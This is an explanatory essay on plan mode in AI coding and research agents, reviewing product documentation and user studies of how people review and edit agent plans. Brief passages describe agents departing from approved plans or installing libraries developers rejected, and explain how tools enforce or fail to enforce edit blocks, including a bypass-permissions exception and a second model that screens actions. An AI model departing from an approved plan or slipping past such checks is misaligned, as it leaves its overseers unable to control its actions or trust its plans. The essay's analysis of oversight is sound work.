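In Claude Code, the developer turns on plan mode by pressing Shift+Tab or starting a request with "/plan". The agent then explores the project by reading files and running commands, and it may ask questions. In the command-line version of Copilot, according to GitHub (2026), the agent asks about the feature's scope and design decisions before it writes a plan. For the password reset, the agent could find the existing mail service or ask about it at this stage.

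Next, the agent writes the plan. In *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?*, Armin Ronacher (2025) inspected how Claude Code did this in December 2025. The agent wrote the plan as an ordinary text file in a special folder. Under the tool's instructions, the plan had to be short enough to scan quickly but detailed enough to carry out. It also had to give the paths of the most important files to be changed and include only the model's recommended approach, without alternatives.

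These instructions affect what a reviewer can notice. The list of files might include the file that records the project's libraries, which would hint at the new mail library. But the plan wouldn't list the existing service as an option the agent had considered and rejected. Anthropic's *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point*, a lesson for engineering teams, recommends asking the agent which options it rejected, which step is riskiest and what the change could break.

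When the file is finished, the agent signals that the plan is ready, and Claude Code shows the developer the contents. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes* documentation as of November 2026, the developer can usually approve the plan and let the agent work in auto mode, approve it and check each edit, or keep planning and tell the agent what to change. They can also open the plan in a text editor and rewrite it before approving. Shift+Tab normally turns plan mode on and off, but it approves the plan while the approval menu is open, so a developer who presses it to leave plan mode will start the work.

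In auto mode, a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the developer and blocks those that look dangerous or go beyond the request. It would probably let the agent install an ordinary mail library. A developer who approves the plan and lets the agent run in auto mode might therefore not make another decision until the feature is finished.

After approval, the agent reads the plan file and starts editing. The plan guides the agent, but the implementation may still depart from it. In its lesson, Anthropic tells engineers to update the saved plan whenever this happens.

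### Which limits the tool enforces

Companies often describe plan mode as read-only, which can mean either that the tool blocks edits or that it instructs the model not to make any. In December 2025, Claude Code relied on repeated instructions to the model not to edit anything except the plan. The editing tools remained available, and Ronacher found no other enforcement. By September 2026, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* described a block on edits until the developer approves a plan.

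From the start, plan mode in Google's command-line agent has removed the agent's access to some of its tools, according to Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin (2026) in *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI*. OpenAI recommends switching Codex to a read-only setting to plan without making changes, and uses the computer's operating system to enforce such limits.

| Tool and date | What prevents edits to the project during planning |
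|---|---|
| Claude Code, December 2025 | Instructions to the model |
| Gemini CLI, March 2026 | A reduced set of tools |
| Codex, March 2026 | A read-only setting that the operating system enforces |
| Claude Code, November 2026 | A block in the tool, with an exception for some terminal sessions |

Claude Code blocks edits during planning, except in terminal sessions that developers start with "bypass permissions" available, a mode that lets the agent act almost entirely without approval. The exception applies even if the developer hasn't switched to bypass mode. Anthropic's lesson omits this exception and tells engineers that Claude cannot edit files until they accept the plan.

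Commands are harder to restrict than edits because a command that seems to explore the project can also change it. In other Claude Code sessions, the second model reviews these commands if auto mode is available. Otherwise, the developer must approve any command outside a built-in list of read-only ones. The December entry in the table comes from an outsider's inspection of the tool, while the others come from the companies' own descriptions.

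### How experienced developers plan

For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, researchers observed 13 developers and surveyed 99 others between August and October 2025. All had at least three years of professional experience. Each of the 13 worked for 45 minutes on a task they had chosen, mostly with Cursor or Claude Code, while thinking aloud.

Eleven of the 13 developers had some design work to do, and all 11 controlled the design through a plan. Eight wrote the plan themselves, two revised a draft the agent wrote, and one wrote a plan and had the agent polish it. The remaining two developers were only debugging.

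The developers usually handed the agent a small part of the plan at a time. Two developers had plans of about 70 steps, but neither ever had the agent carry out more than six at once. The average number of steps per prompt ranged from 1.0 to 5.0 across developers, with a median of 1.8. One developer wrote a prompt with three steps for letting users score annotations: add a field to the data, add keyboard shortcuts, and display the scores. At the end of the prompt, the developer told the agent to do only the first step.

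A researcher counted these steps by hand, treating each separate instruction or question as one step. "Send the reset email" would therefore count as one step, even though it includes choosing a library. Handing over one step at a time wouldn't show that choice in the plan, but it would give the developer a smaller change to check afterwards.

Developers who reviewed or revised an agent's plan looked for more than technical mistakes. One, who was building a login system and was unfamiliar with the task, always checked that they could test each proposed part together with the rest. Another wanted to make sure the plan met stakeholders' requirements. The first developer and one other participant also rejected libraries that the agent tried to install during the work, so reviewing the plan apparently hadn't settled every choice of library.

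The survey respondents trusted agents more to follow plans than to make them. Of those who mentioned following well-defined plans, 28 considered agents suitable and two did not. For high-level planning, such as designing a system's architecture, 13 considered them suitable and 23 unsuitable. Only five mentioned choosing technologies or libraries, and four of them were against leaving that choice to an agent. Some who opposed full delegation still used agents to challenge their ideas or point out blind spots.

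These developers may plan more than most. The researchers found 12 of the 13 through their own networks, and being watched may have made them more careful. The survey went to people active in AI-related projects on GitHub, who probably like these tools more than the average developer. The study also didn't compare work with and without a plan, so it can't show that planning improved the code. In *Plan mode*, Cursor's announcement of the feature, Smith claims that planning improved code significantly, but this is a company's account of its own product, and experiments would be better evidence.

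### Working out the approach together

Dhanorkar and colleagues found four forms of oversight in their interviews with 17 developers, and planning with the agent was one of them.

| Form of oversight | What the developer does | In the password reset |
|---|---|---|
| A priori control | Sets limits and standing instructions before delegating a task | Forbids new mail libraries in the instruction file |
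| Co-planning | Works out the goal and approach with the agent | Asks which mail service the agent will use |
| Real-time monitoring | Watches the agent work and steps in when needed | Stops the agent as it installs the library |
| Post hoc review | Checks and corrects the finished work | Finds the library in the diff |

Developers planned with agents partly because an agent working alone could make inconsistent choices. One developer had watched an agent make an important technical decision in one part of a project, then make a different one for the same problem hours later. An agent might, for example, send order confirmations through one service and password resets through another. To avoid such inconsistencies, developers drafted plans with the agent and refined them over several rounds. One used the drafts to agree on the main components and how data would move between them. Another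 told the agent which approach was correct whenever several were possible.

Some developers worked through a series of documents before any coding. One began with product requirements, then moved to a technical specification, a user experience design, an implementation plan and finally a list of small tasks. Another had an agent research the issue, questioned that agent until there was enough context, and had a final agent turn the result into a prompt for the coding agent.

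Developers sometimes supplied part of the code when written descriptions didn't work. After the agent's plan repeatedly missed the point, one developer wrote the central part of the solution and left the rest to the agent. In the shop, a line of code that calls the existing mail service could be clearer than a paragraph about it, because the line identifies the exact service.

Developers also divided tasks into pieces that they could test independently and that had few effects on the rest of the program. With smaller pieces, the agent makes fewer decisions without knowing the whole application. The shop's developer could first ask for a function that sends a message through the existing mail service, and test it before requesting the reset tokens and the page for the new password. This would settle the choice of mail service before the agent built anything that depends on it.

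Developers found it hard to know how much to specify. One gave the example of a plan to travel from X to Y with a stop at T. An agent might build in the stop exactly as described when the developer wanted its length to be adjustable. Others explained too much, for example by telling the agent to use Python when they thought that was obvious. At some point, this guidance takes more effort than the agent saves, and the developers couldn't always tell in advance where that point was.

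Developers who have put this effort into a plan may also trust it too much afterwards. When reviewing finished work, five of the 17 relied heavily on the plan as an accurate account of what the agent had done. One said, "I just look at the plan." They objected to anything they disliked but paid little attention to what the agent did in between.

This shortcut fails if the agent departs from the plan. It can fail even if the agent follows the plan, since using the new mail library doesn't contradict the step "Send the reset email". The interviews show that some developers take this shortcut, but not how often they miss a problem as a result.

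### Plans saved in public repositories

*An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, 2026) searched for plans that developers had saved in public projects. In May 2026, the researchers screened 36,710 GitHub repositories for files in plan folders named after Cursor, Claude Code and Gemini, and found 85 files in 10 repositories. One Salesforce project, an extension for the code editor VS Code, contained 66 of them. A single developer had contributed 67 of the 85 files across two Salesforce projects.

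Seventy-eight of the plans appeared in one commit and never changed afterwards. Developers may have revised these plans before committing them, but the repository would contain only the last version. The history also doesn't show whether a person or an agent drafted a plan, or whether anyone used it. Abubakar and colleagues reasonably describe most of the files as short-lived task records rather than maintained documents, though their sample largely reflects one developer's habits.

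The 10 repositories are also weak evidence of how many projects use plans. According to Cursor's *Plan Mode*, Cursor saves plans in the user's home directory by default, so they enter the project only if the user moves them there. Only three of the 13 developers in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* saved plans in separate files during the session. The search also missed plans in general documentation folders and any that developers had deleted. Cursor had introduced plan mode only about seven months before the search.

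The files are more useful as examples of what a plan contains. They averaged 876 words. Fifty-four had sections on implementation steps, 46 on the files or locations involved, 40 on testing, and 21 on design constraints and decisions. The 19 files outside the main Salesforce project had the same broad kinds of content, so these aren't peculiar to one developer.

Abubakar and colleagues suggest that a plan lacking steps, locations or tests is probably underspecified. The advice is sensible, but their study can't establish it, because they counted which sections were common and didn't compare the code that different plans produced. A plan for the password reset could include all three and still specify the wrong mail library.

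This sample can support the claim that a few projects preserve detailed plans with similar kinds of content, but it is too skewed to show how often developers plan, how often they revise a plan before approving it, or whether saved plans improve the work.

### What a rejected plan may mean

Company data cover many more plans but in much less detail. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of requests to approve single actions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely than single actions. It published the figures in an announcement that argues for replacing most single-action approvals with automated checks, and it doesn't explain what counts as a rejection.

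The wording of the menu matters here. In Anthropic's documentation, the only option that refuses a plan is "No, keep planning". If the 39 percent counts uses of this option, it combines several different responses to the password reset plan:

- The plan is wrong, because it installs a new mail library.
- The plan is acceptable, but the developer wants the link to expire after 15 minutes.
- The developer changes their mind on reading it and decides that customers should log in with an emailed link instead of a password.
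- The developer never wanted a plan, since the agent could enter plan mode by itself when Ronacher examined the tool.

Other products separate some of these responses. Replit's *Plan mode* has one button to revise a plan and another to discard it. Unity's *Assistant plan mode* also distinguishes denying a plan from giving feedback on it. Researchers could use logs from such tools to measure how often people want a different version and how often they want no plan at all.

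A rejection rate per plan also differs from a rejection rate per task. If every task eventually ended with an approved plan, a 39 percent rejection rate would mean about 64 rejections for every 100 approvals. Those rejections could come from many developers who each asked for one change, or from a minority who sent their plans back repeatedly. A developer who opens the plan in a text editor, replaces the mail library and then approves it may be counted as having approved it without changes, even though they caught the problem.

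The figure alone therefore doesn't show careful review. If the developer rejects the first plan because of the expiry time, then approves a second version that still installs the library, the count goes up by one rejection even though the developer missed the more serious problem. Approvals are just as hard to interpret, since people may have read some good plans closely and approved some bad ones without reading them.

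The contrast with single actions is also inconclusive. Anthropic acknowledges that most requests to approve single actions are probably for safe, routine commands, so even a careful person would approve nearly all of them. A plan contains many choices, and a person can reject it because of any one of them. People who turn on plan mode also often want to discuss the approach first.

The 39 percent figure suggests that many users treat a plan as something they can change. To find out how well they review plans, researchers would need to compare rejected plans with the versions the same people later approved and check which problems remained.

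## Experiments on whether editing the plan improves the result

To test whether editing a plan improves the result, which approval and rejection rates don't show, researchers can give some people a plan they can edit and others a plan they can't, then compare the outcomes. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) did this with 248 people and found that editing fixed a few flawed plans but damaged some sound ones. The tasks were everyday errands such as booking flights, and related studies used spreadsheets, data analysis and web searches, so these results apply to coding agents only by analogy.

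### Early studies of editable steps

Two studies tested editable steps before coding tools had plan modes. Liu, Sarkar and colleagues (2023), in *What It Wants Me To Say*, built an Excel add-in that used OpenAI's Codex model to turn a request into Python code. The add-in ran the code and showed users the result but not the code. For half of the 24 participants, it also translated the code back into short English steps, which they could edit and run again. The other half got general advice, such as breaking the task into steps themselves and stating what kind of output they wanted.

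Both groups completed all three tasks, with no significant difference in time or number of requests. But seeing the steps helped people recognize partly correct answers. In one task, participants had to find houses that met three criteria, and the code often checked only one or two. People who saw the steps were more likely to keep the partial answer and ask for the rest, while the others more often reworked the whole request. The steps described code that had already run, so participants were correcting a result rather than a plan.

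*Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) compared three tools that ran on GPT-4 Turbo. The first was an ordinary chat. The second laid out the whole analysis as editable assumptions about the data, an editable plan, and code. The third worked through one small step at a time, with editable assumptions before each piece of code. Eighteen people with Python experience did two tasks with each tool. The researchers chose tasks that the tools always failed without human help, so participants would have something to correct.

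Participants felt more in control with the two editable tools and found it easier to fix mistakes and check the results, but they didn't finish significantly faster. In 31 of 108 attempts, they said they had finished while errors remained, and the researcher had to give a hint. They needed 13 hints with the chat, 10 with the full plan and 8 with the step-by-step tool, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The chat also lacked editable code and a way to ask side questions about the code, so the editable plan may not be the only reason participants felt more in control with the other tools.

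### How the Plan-Then-Execute experiment worked

He et al. recruited participants through Prolific and assigned them to four groups of 60 to 64. One group could edit the agent's plan, one could supervise its execution, one could do both, and one could do neither. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. It acted in a simulation, so nobody exchanged real money or booked real flights.

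The agent wrote a plan of numbered steps with substeps. Some participants could edit the plan by rewriting its text, adding or deleting steps, or splitting one step into two. The agent then turned each main step into a single action, such as setting an alarm. Participants who supervised the execution could approve each action, give feedback in words, or choose a different action and fill in its details themselves.

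All participants worked on the same six tasks. In a pilot study, nine people had rated how risky it would be to rely on an AI assistant for each task. The three high-risk tasks were exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill and booking a television repair, and the three low-risk tasks were setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. All the high-risk tasks came with flawed plans and all the low-risk tasks with sound ones, so the experiment can't separate the effect of risk from the effect of plan quality.

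The researchers measured three main things:

- **Plan quality:** They rated each plan from 1 to 5, where 5 meant that it covered every requirement and gave all the necessary details.
- **Execution accuracy:** They checked whether the agent's actions produced the correct result, ignoring harmless extras such as an additional flight search.
- **Calibrated trust:** They asked participants whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. Trust counted as calibrated if someone trusted a plan rated 5 or distrusted a plan with a lower rating. They asked a similar question about the execution.

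### One task from plan to outcome

In the currency task, the user asks the agent to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and to sell 5,000 dollars for euros. The table shows a shortened version of the agent's plan and the correction participants needed to make.

| Agent's plan | Corrected plan |
|---|---|
| 1. Log in to the account | 1. Log in to the account |
| 2. Conduct the transactions: buy 10,000 euros, then sell 5,000 dollars | 2. Buy 10,000 euros |
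| | 3. Sell 5,000 dollars |

The agent could perform only one action for each main step, as the tutorial had explained. In the original plan, the sale of dollars had no main step of its own, so the agent logged in, bought the euros and never sold the dollars. The plan still looks complete because it mentions both transactions. To fix it, a participant had to move the sale into its own main step by clicking "Split step" beside it.

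Nobody who had to use the original plan got the correct result. Supervising the execution didn't help them, because they couldn't add a missing step at that stage. Among those who could edit the plan, only 10 percent succeeded without supervising the execution and 13 percent while supervising it.

### When editing helped and when it did damage

The next table shows how often each group got the correct result.

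| Task | Rating of the agent's plan | No involvement | Plan editing only | Execution only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 2 | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | 3 | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Television repair | 3 | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Alarms | 5 | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Flights | 5 | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | 5 | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

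Plan editing significantly improved accuracy only in the currency task and significantly reduced it in the alarm task. It also lowered the average plan rating in the television repair task and in all three tasks that began with a sound plan.

In the alarm task, deleting one step could spoil a correct plan. The user wants an alarm at 7:30 every weekday morning, except on Thursday, when it should ring at 8:00 in the evening. The agent's plan had three correct steps: set the weekday alarm, cancel it for Thursday, and set the new Thursday alarm. Someone who deleted the second step, perhaps because the third seemed to cover it, would still have an alarm on Thursday morning. Across all the tasks, participants deleted steps 394 times, added them 183 times and split them 126 times.

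Two features of the study affect how much damage editing appears to do. The researchers excluded four participants who had each produced more than three low-quality plans. Only people who could edit could have produced such plans, so the exclusion makes editing look somewhat safer than it was. On the other hand, paid participants who were given a plan editor may have felt they ought to change something, whereas in an ordinary tool they might have approved the alarm plan as it was.

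Supervising the execution helped most with the trip to Japan. The plan was sound, but the agent usually selected an itinerary that didn't match the request. Editing the plan couldn't prevent this mistake, while participants who supervised the execution could correct it. He and colleagues conclude that involvement in execution brings more consistent benefits than involvement in planning. But supervising the execution showed a clear benefit only on this task, and among people who couldn't edit the plan, those who supervised were no more accurate on average than those who didn't.

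### Trust in a plausible but wrong plan

In the currency task, 89 percent of the participants with no involvement and 80 percent of those who could only supervise the execution trusted the agent's plan, which failed for all of them.

In five of the six tasks, being able to edit the plan didn't significantly affect how accurately participants judged whether to trust it. In the alarm task, it made them worse at judging whether the plan was sound. Their general trust in the agent, measured by a questionnaire at the end, didn't change significantly. However, participants who edited plans were less confident in them than those with no involvement, and editing increased mental demand and frustration.

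He and colleagues suggest that the plans misled people because they looked plausible. Each plan had a clear, numbered structure and covered most of the request. One participant found the planning stage difficult and "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". The explanation is reasonable, but the researchers didn't compare plausible plans with less plausible ones that had the same faults.

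The study's measure of trust also exaggerates overtrust in one task. The researchers rated the credit card plan 3 out of 5, so anyone who trusted it counted as mistaken. But the agent got the correct result for 78 percent of the people who had no involvement. Trusting a plan with a missing detail can be reasonable if the agent usually fills in that detail. The currency task is better evidence of overtrust because its plan never worked.

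The accuracy figures come from GPT-3.5-turbo, so they are limited evidence about current tools. Even with a plan rated 5, the agent failed in about a third of cases, mostly because it filled in the wrong details for an action or couldn't produce a valid one. The rule of one action per step was also specific to this system, and a current agent would probably make both currency transactions from the original plan. The findings about how people read plans depend less on the model.

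The experiment also left out one of the main reasons to edit a plan, which is to improve it by adding what only the user knows, as the shop's developer could with the mail service. Participants worked from written requests the researchers had chosen and had no preferences of their own about the alarms or the euros, so the experiment tested only whether people can correct an agent's mistakes.

### Sharing the plan and the work in Magentic-UI

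*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype from Microsoft Research that lets people contribute this kind of knowledge before and during a task. A lead agent directs other agents that browse the web, write code and handle files. The lead agent asks a question if the request is unclear, then writes a plan in ordinary language. The person can edit the plan directly or change it by sending a message, much as in Cocoa, a similar tool for scientific research. The lead agent revises the plan after each round of changes, and the work starts when the person accepts it.

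After that, the person can still pause the agent, take control of its web browser and hand it back. The agent can ask for help when it gets stuck, and it must get approval before replacing the plan. This avoids the problem in the currency task, where participants who noticed the missing sale during execution could no longer add it.

The researchers first tested the system with a language model in place of the person. They used 162 questions from GAIA, a set of test tasks that can require web browsing, reading files and writing code. The agents ran on GPT-4o.

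| Set-up | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Magentic-UI alone | 30.3% |
| With a simulated user that ran on a stronger model, o4-mini | 42.6% |
| With a simulated user that had a human-written solution plan | 51.9% |

The gains are large, but they don't measure the effect of plan editing alone, because the simulated user also helped when the agent asked and supplied an answer if the agent didn't produce one. The simulated user with the solution plan gave the final answer in 18 percent of the tasks. If many of those answers were right, they could account for much of the 22-point gain. Isolating the effect of planning would require a version in which the simulated user only commented on the plan.

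Mozannar and colleagues describe these results as a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because a real person can step in at any time. But a real person can also miss a fault or spoil a good plan, as many did in the currency and alarm tasks. A simulated user that has a correct solution and responds to every plan may well do better than an impatient person who doesn't have the solution.

The researchers also watched 12 people use Magentic-UI for about an hour each. Participants ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes in a file, and working out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Seven edited plans before the work began, usually to add their own preferences. Several valued this, and one called planning together a favorite part of the interface. The system scored 74.58 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, though only five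 of the 12 agreed they would like to use it frequently.

This study is good evidence that people want to edit plans and that they use their edits to say what they prefer. It doesn't show whether the edits improved the results, since every participant had the same editor and the researchers didn't compare the outcomes of edited and unedited plans.

### What must hold for an edit to help

An edit can correct a plan only if the fault is visible in the plan, the person recognizes it, and the agent follows the edit.

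People need to understand the task, and sometimes the agent, to recognize a fault in a plan. Participants in the currency task could read the whole plan, but to spot the fault they also had to remember that the agent performed one action per step. One person who used Magentic-UI said they were "generally quite lenient on the plans" because the system was unfamiliar. In the shop, a developer who knows why the team uses one mail service would object to a step that installs another, but a new colleague might approve it. People who notice a problem don't always act on it. Another Magentic-UI participant saw that the agent was looking up aquarium prices outside the official website but decided to trust it.

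The wording of a step affects whether users can see a fault in it. Liu and colleagues asked participants how many times New Orleans had won the Super Bowl. For some of them, the add-in produced the step "select rows where column Host City is New Orleans", which counts the games played in the city instead of the games its team won. One participant with little programming experience spotted this immediately and pointed the tool to the "Winner" column. A vaguer step, such as "count the New Orleans games", would have hidden the mistake, just as "Send the reset email" doesn't name the mail library.

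More detailed plans would make more faults visible, but they would also be harder to read. Some participants in *Plan-Then-Execute* already found the plans too detailed, and five people in the Magentic-UI study complained that plans were wordy and packed several ideas into one step. As with requests, the details most worth including are probably those that people can't easily check in the finished work.

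The agent also has to carry out the edit without undoing something else. When Liu and colleagues fed the English steps back into their tool unchanged, it produced the same output only about 85 percent of the time. In Kazemitabaar and colleagues' study, changing an early step made the tool regenerate everything after it, which erased participants' edits to later steps, so some people avoided useful changes. Three of the 12 Magentic-UI participants were disappointed that the system didn't take up their changes to the plan, although four others thought it followed plans faithfully. Newer models may carry out edits more reliably.

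These conditions explain why a particular edit works. Whether people should edit plans routinely also depends on how many plans are faulty to begin with. Suppose one plan in ten has a fault as hard to spot as the one in the currency task, and people who edit fix 13 percent of those. They would save about one task in a hundred. If they also spoiled 2 percent of the sound plans, they would do more harm than good. As agents make fewer mistakes, correcting them becomes a weaker reason to edit.

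Adding a constraint that only the person knows is still a good reason to edit a plan. The shop's developer has much better reason to add the mail service than to rearrange steps that merely look unfamiliar. A repeat of *Plan-Then-Execute* with a 2026 model could test this difference by giving participants a mix of sound plans, plans containing the agent's mistakes, and plans that conflict with a preference only the participant knows.

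## How knowledge workers scope and edit a research agent's plan

People who give work to a research agent also have information the agent lacks, but they often have a less definite idea of the result they want than a developer does. Suppose the online shop outgrows its mail service, and the developer uses a deep-research agent, which writes long reports with citations, to choose a new one. If the agent started searching immediately, it would have to guess what the developer counts as a good service.

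### What the person has to decide

| Decision | In the mail-service request |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the developer want the cheapest service or the most reliable one? |
| Boundaries | Must the company store customer data in Europe? |
| Sources | Are the companies' own claims good enough, or only independent tests? |
| Depth | Should the agent compare three services or thirty? |
| Form | Should it return a recommendation, a table or a full report? |

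Realistic requests leave just as much open. Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, wrote 100 test requests whose mix of topics resembles what people ask Qwen DeepResearch, an Alibaba research agent. One is for "a framework or summary of economic turning points and their driving factors", with no country or period given and the form of the answer left unsettled. Another is much easier to act on because it is for a comparison of how two named antidepressants cause drowsiness and nausea.

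The person often can't make these decisions before the research starts. Someone new to a topic doesn't know which distinctions matter. The shop's developer may not know that some mail services charge by the message and others by the number of contacts, so they can't say which prices to compare. Other decisions depend on what the agent finds. If only four companies store data in Europe, comparing all of them is easy, but the developer won't know that until the agent has done the research.

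The team behind Google's Gemini Deep Research discusses ambiguous requests in *The Inventors of Deep Research* (2025), a Latent Space podcast interview. Their example is "tell me about batteries", which could mean recent inventions or one particular battery chemistry. They also say that people using such a product often don't know what to look for.

### Clarifying questions and editable plans

An agent can respond to an unclear request by asking questions, by proposing a plan for the person to edit, or by starting anyway. Google chose to have the agent propose a plan when it launched Deep Research in December 2024. The team explained in an interview that it chose not to rely on questions alone because a plan also teaches users something about the topic. Its example was a request to compare milk and meat regulations in the United States and Europe. The plan might include a step on which additives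 each side allows, and a user who had never thought about additives could then decide whether they mattered.

OpenAI started with questions and added a plan later.

| Product and date | What happens before the research starts |
|---|---|
| Gemini, December 2024 | The agent shows a plan that the user can refine |
| ChatGPT, early 2025 | The agent usually asks follow-up questions |
| Qwen, 2025 | The agent asks several clarifying questions |
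| Gemini, January 2026 | The user can choose sources, then select "Edit plan" or "Start research" |
| ChatGPT, June and November 2026 | The agent may ask questions, and it proposes a plan that the user can edit |

The early ChatGPT entry comes from OpenAI's *How educators are using deep research*, a newsletter from when only Pro subscribers had the tool. The latest comes from OpenAI's help page, *Deep research in ChatGPT*, which says users can change the plan before the research begins but doesn't specify whether the agent waits for their approval. Neither OpenAI's nor Google's help page describes a run without a plan, but selecting "Start research" in Gemini without reading the plan is much the same as starting immediately.

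Both products have separate settings for sources. In ChatGPT, users can restrict the research to websites they list, or have the agent prioritize those sites while still searching the rest of the web. According to Google's *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps*, users can deselect Google Search to limit the research to other sources, such as their own email or files. The shop's developer could exclude the mail companies' own websites by restricting ChatGPT to independent sites, if they already know which ones are worth reading.

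Depth is harder for users to control. Google's team built a version of Deep Research that took about 15 minutes and another that took about five, and released the faster one. The team worried that users given a switch for more thorough work would always turn it on. One team member would rather not make such choices as a user either, saying "I come with a query, you figure it out."

Many users apparently feel the same about the plan. The team says nobody edited it in early tests, even though users could do so by sending a message. The team then added an edit button to make the option more noticeable, but most people still pressed start. The team gave no figures, and the habit may have changed since the interview in February 2025.

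In *First impressions of the new Gemini Deep Research (with 2.5 Pro)* (2025), a user who almost never edited plans blamed the interface. Gemini hid the plan behind a button and displayed "Start Research" prominently. After an edit, it produced an entirely new plan without marking the changes, so the user couldn't easily tell whether the new plan reflected their comment. The user found OpenAI's clarifying questions more useful.

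In Google's *6 tips to get the most out of Gemini Deep Research*, a member of the team tells users not to overthink the first request because they can adjust the plan before the work begins. This is good advice for people who read the plan, but if they start the research without reading it, the agent has only their short first request to work from.

A question is harder to overlook than a plan, but it helps only if the person can answer it. The shop's developer probably knows whether the company must store customer data in Europe, or can ask a colleague. But asking them whether to compare prices by message or by contact may only confuse them. If the plan instead included a step that compares both kinds of price, they would learn the difference and could decide later.

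A poor plan was also harder to correct in the early products. Latent Space complained that users of Gemini and OpenAI's agent couldn't edit the plan after work began. By November 2026, ChatGPT users could interrupt a run to change its focus or sources.

### A plan in a shared document

In these products, the person comments on work that the agent will do alone. In *Cocoa*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026) tested an arrangement in which a researcher and an agent write the plan in a shared document and divide the steps between them.

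They first interviewed nine doctoral students and studied their project documents. All nine wanted help finding and understanding literature but preferred to do the higher-level reasoning themselves. One didn't want to automate reading and experimenting with ideas because "the process is as helpful as the final result".

Cocoa works inside a document editor, where researchers already keep notes and to-do lists. The researcher highlights a question, such as how AI agents could ask people for feedback. The agent reads the question and the rest of the document, then proposes several plans. The plan the researcher picks appears below the question as a list of steps that they can edit like any other text.

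In Cocoa, each step of the plan has a switch that assigns it to the agent or the researcher. The researcher might have the agent list relevant topics, add some important papers themselves, and then have the agent search for similar ones. If they change a step so much that the later steps no longer make sense, Cocoa replaces those steps with new suggestions.

The researcher can run the whole plan or one step at a time. The agent stops when it reaches a step assigned to the researcher. After the agent finishes a step, the researcher can open the results, remove irrelevant papers and add missing ones, and the agent uses the corrected list in the next step. The researcher can also change an earlier step and run it again. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and could search millions of papers through the academic database Semantic Scholar.

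### The comparison with a chat

Between October and December 2024, 14 doctoral students and two postdocs tried Cocoa and an ordinary chat interface that used the same agent and search tools. They worked on open questions from their own projects, so unlike the participants in *Plan-Then-Execute*, they had their own reasons to prefer one plan to another. Each participant thought aloud while using each system for about 25 minutes, and the order of the systems varied. The research team coded the recordings to measure how participants spent their time.

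| Share of the session | Cocoa | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 21.5% | 17.4% |
| Correcting results or doing their own steps | 15.2% | 3.1% |
| Reading results | 33.6% | 54.1% |

Participants spent most of the remaining time waiting for the system or answering the researcher's questions. The categories match only roughly because the chat had no plan to edit. In the chat, "planning" meant sending a message requesting new work, and "correcting" meant sending one that changed or narrowed an earlier result.

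Participants spent a little over five minutes planning in Cocoa, which wasn't a statistically significant difference from the chat. Cocoa mainly changed what they did with the results. They spent significantly less time just reading them and significantly more time changing them.

Participants also rated Cocoa as easier to steer than the chat, with a median of 4 out of 5 compared with 3, and nobody rated the chat higher. The two systems didn't differ significantly in ease of use or in how useful participants found the results.

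The better steering can't be credited to the editable plan alone, because Cocoa also let users edit results and run one step at a time, which the chat did not. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that comparing Cocoa with versions that each lack one feature would show which features mattered. Participants also watched a video about Cocoa and practiced with it for about ten minutes, but received no tutorial for the chat because they already knew how chats work.

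Participants' comments and actions suggest that the combination was important. Several changed the plan in response to a step's output. One reran a paper search to cover their preferred publication venues, then updated the later steps. Another deleted a step on autonomous vehicles because it was a distraction. A third read the agent's summaries and added a step asking what to do next. One participant said that when a chat goes wrong, there are no concrete steps to return to.

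Participants also differed in when they checked the results. Some ran one step at a time and corrected the list of papers before continuing, so that errors in the list wouldn't affect later steps. Others ran the whole plan and read the early results while the agent worked on later ones. They were comfortable doing this because they could still go back and change a step.

### Why most steps stayed as the agent wrote them

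Participants completed 86 steps in Cocoa, or between five and six each.

| What participants did | Count | Compared with 86 completed steps |
|---|---|---|
| Edited a step | 28 | 32.6% |
| Reassigned a step | 15 | 17.4% |
| Added a step | 12 | 14.0% |
| Deleted a step | 4 | 4.7% |

Feng and colleagues conclude that participants accepted most of the proposed steps as they were. Participants also kept most of the results, deleting an average of 2.1 of the 12.9 papers, topics or other items that each step produced. The paper's table gives 36.5 percent for edits, but 28 out of 86 is 32.6 percent, the figure in its text.

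The agent's steps may have been good to begin with. The researchers had shown it examples based on plans that doctoral students wrote in the first study, so its proposals probably resembled what such people would do. Participants had also chosen one plan from several, a choice the table doesn't count. If they avoided the worst plans, they had fewer bad steps to correct.

Alternatively, participants may not have examined the steps. They had only 25 minutes, and many wanted to see what the agent could do. Most of them assigned every step to the agent, including the high-level steps that Cocoa had assigned to them by default. One said there wasn't enough time to work on their own steps. Planning took about one minute per completed step, which is long enough to read a short step, but that minute also included choosing a plan and typing edits.

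Both explanations can be true, so researchers would need to measure the quality of the steps and the attention people paid to them separately.

Experts in each participant's field could measure quality by rating the steps without knowing which ones the participant had changed. Such ratings are uncommon. In *Deep Research*, a survey of the technology, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) write that researchers often judge an agent's planning by the accuracy of its final answer. They also describe current plans as brittle when the question is ambiguous, which is when a person's review would be most valuable.

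Researchers could measure attention by planting bad steps in the plan. For example, if a participant's document says they need recent work, the plan could limit a search to papers from before 2015. Participants who read the plan should change bad steps much more often than sound ones. If they accept both equally often, they probably aren't checking. Eye tracking could also show whether they looked at a step, but not whether they thought about it.

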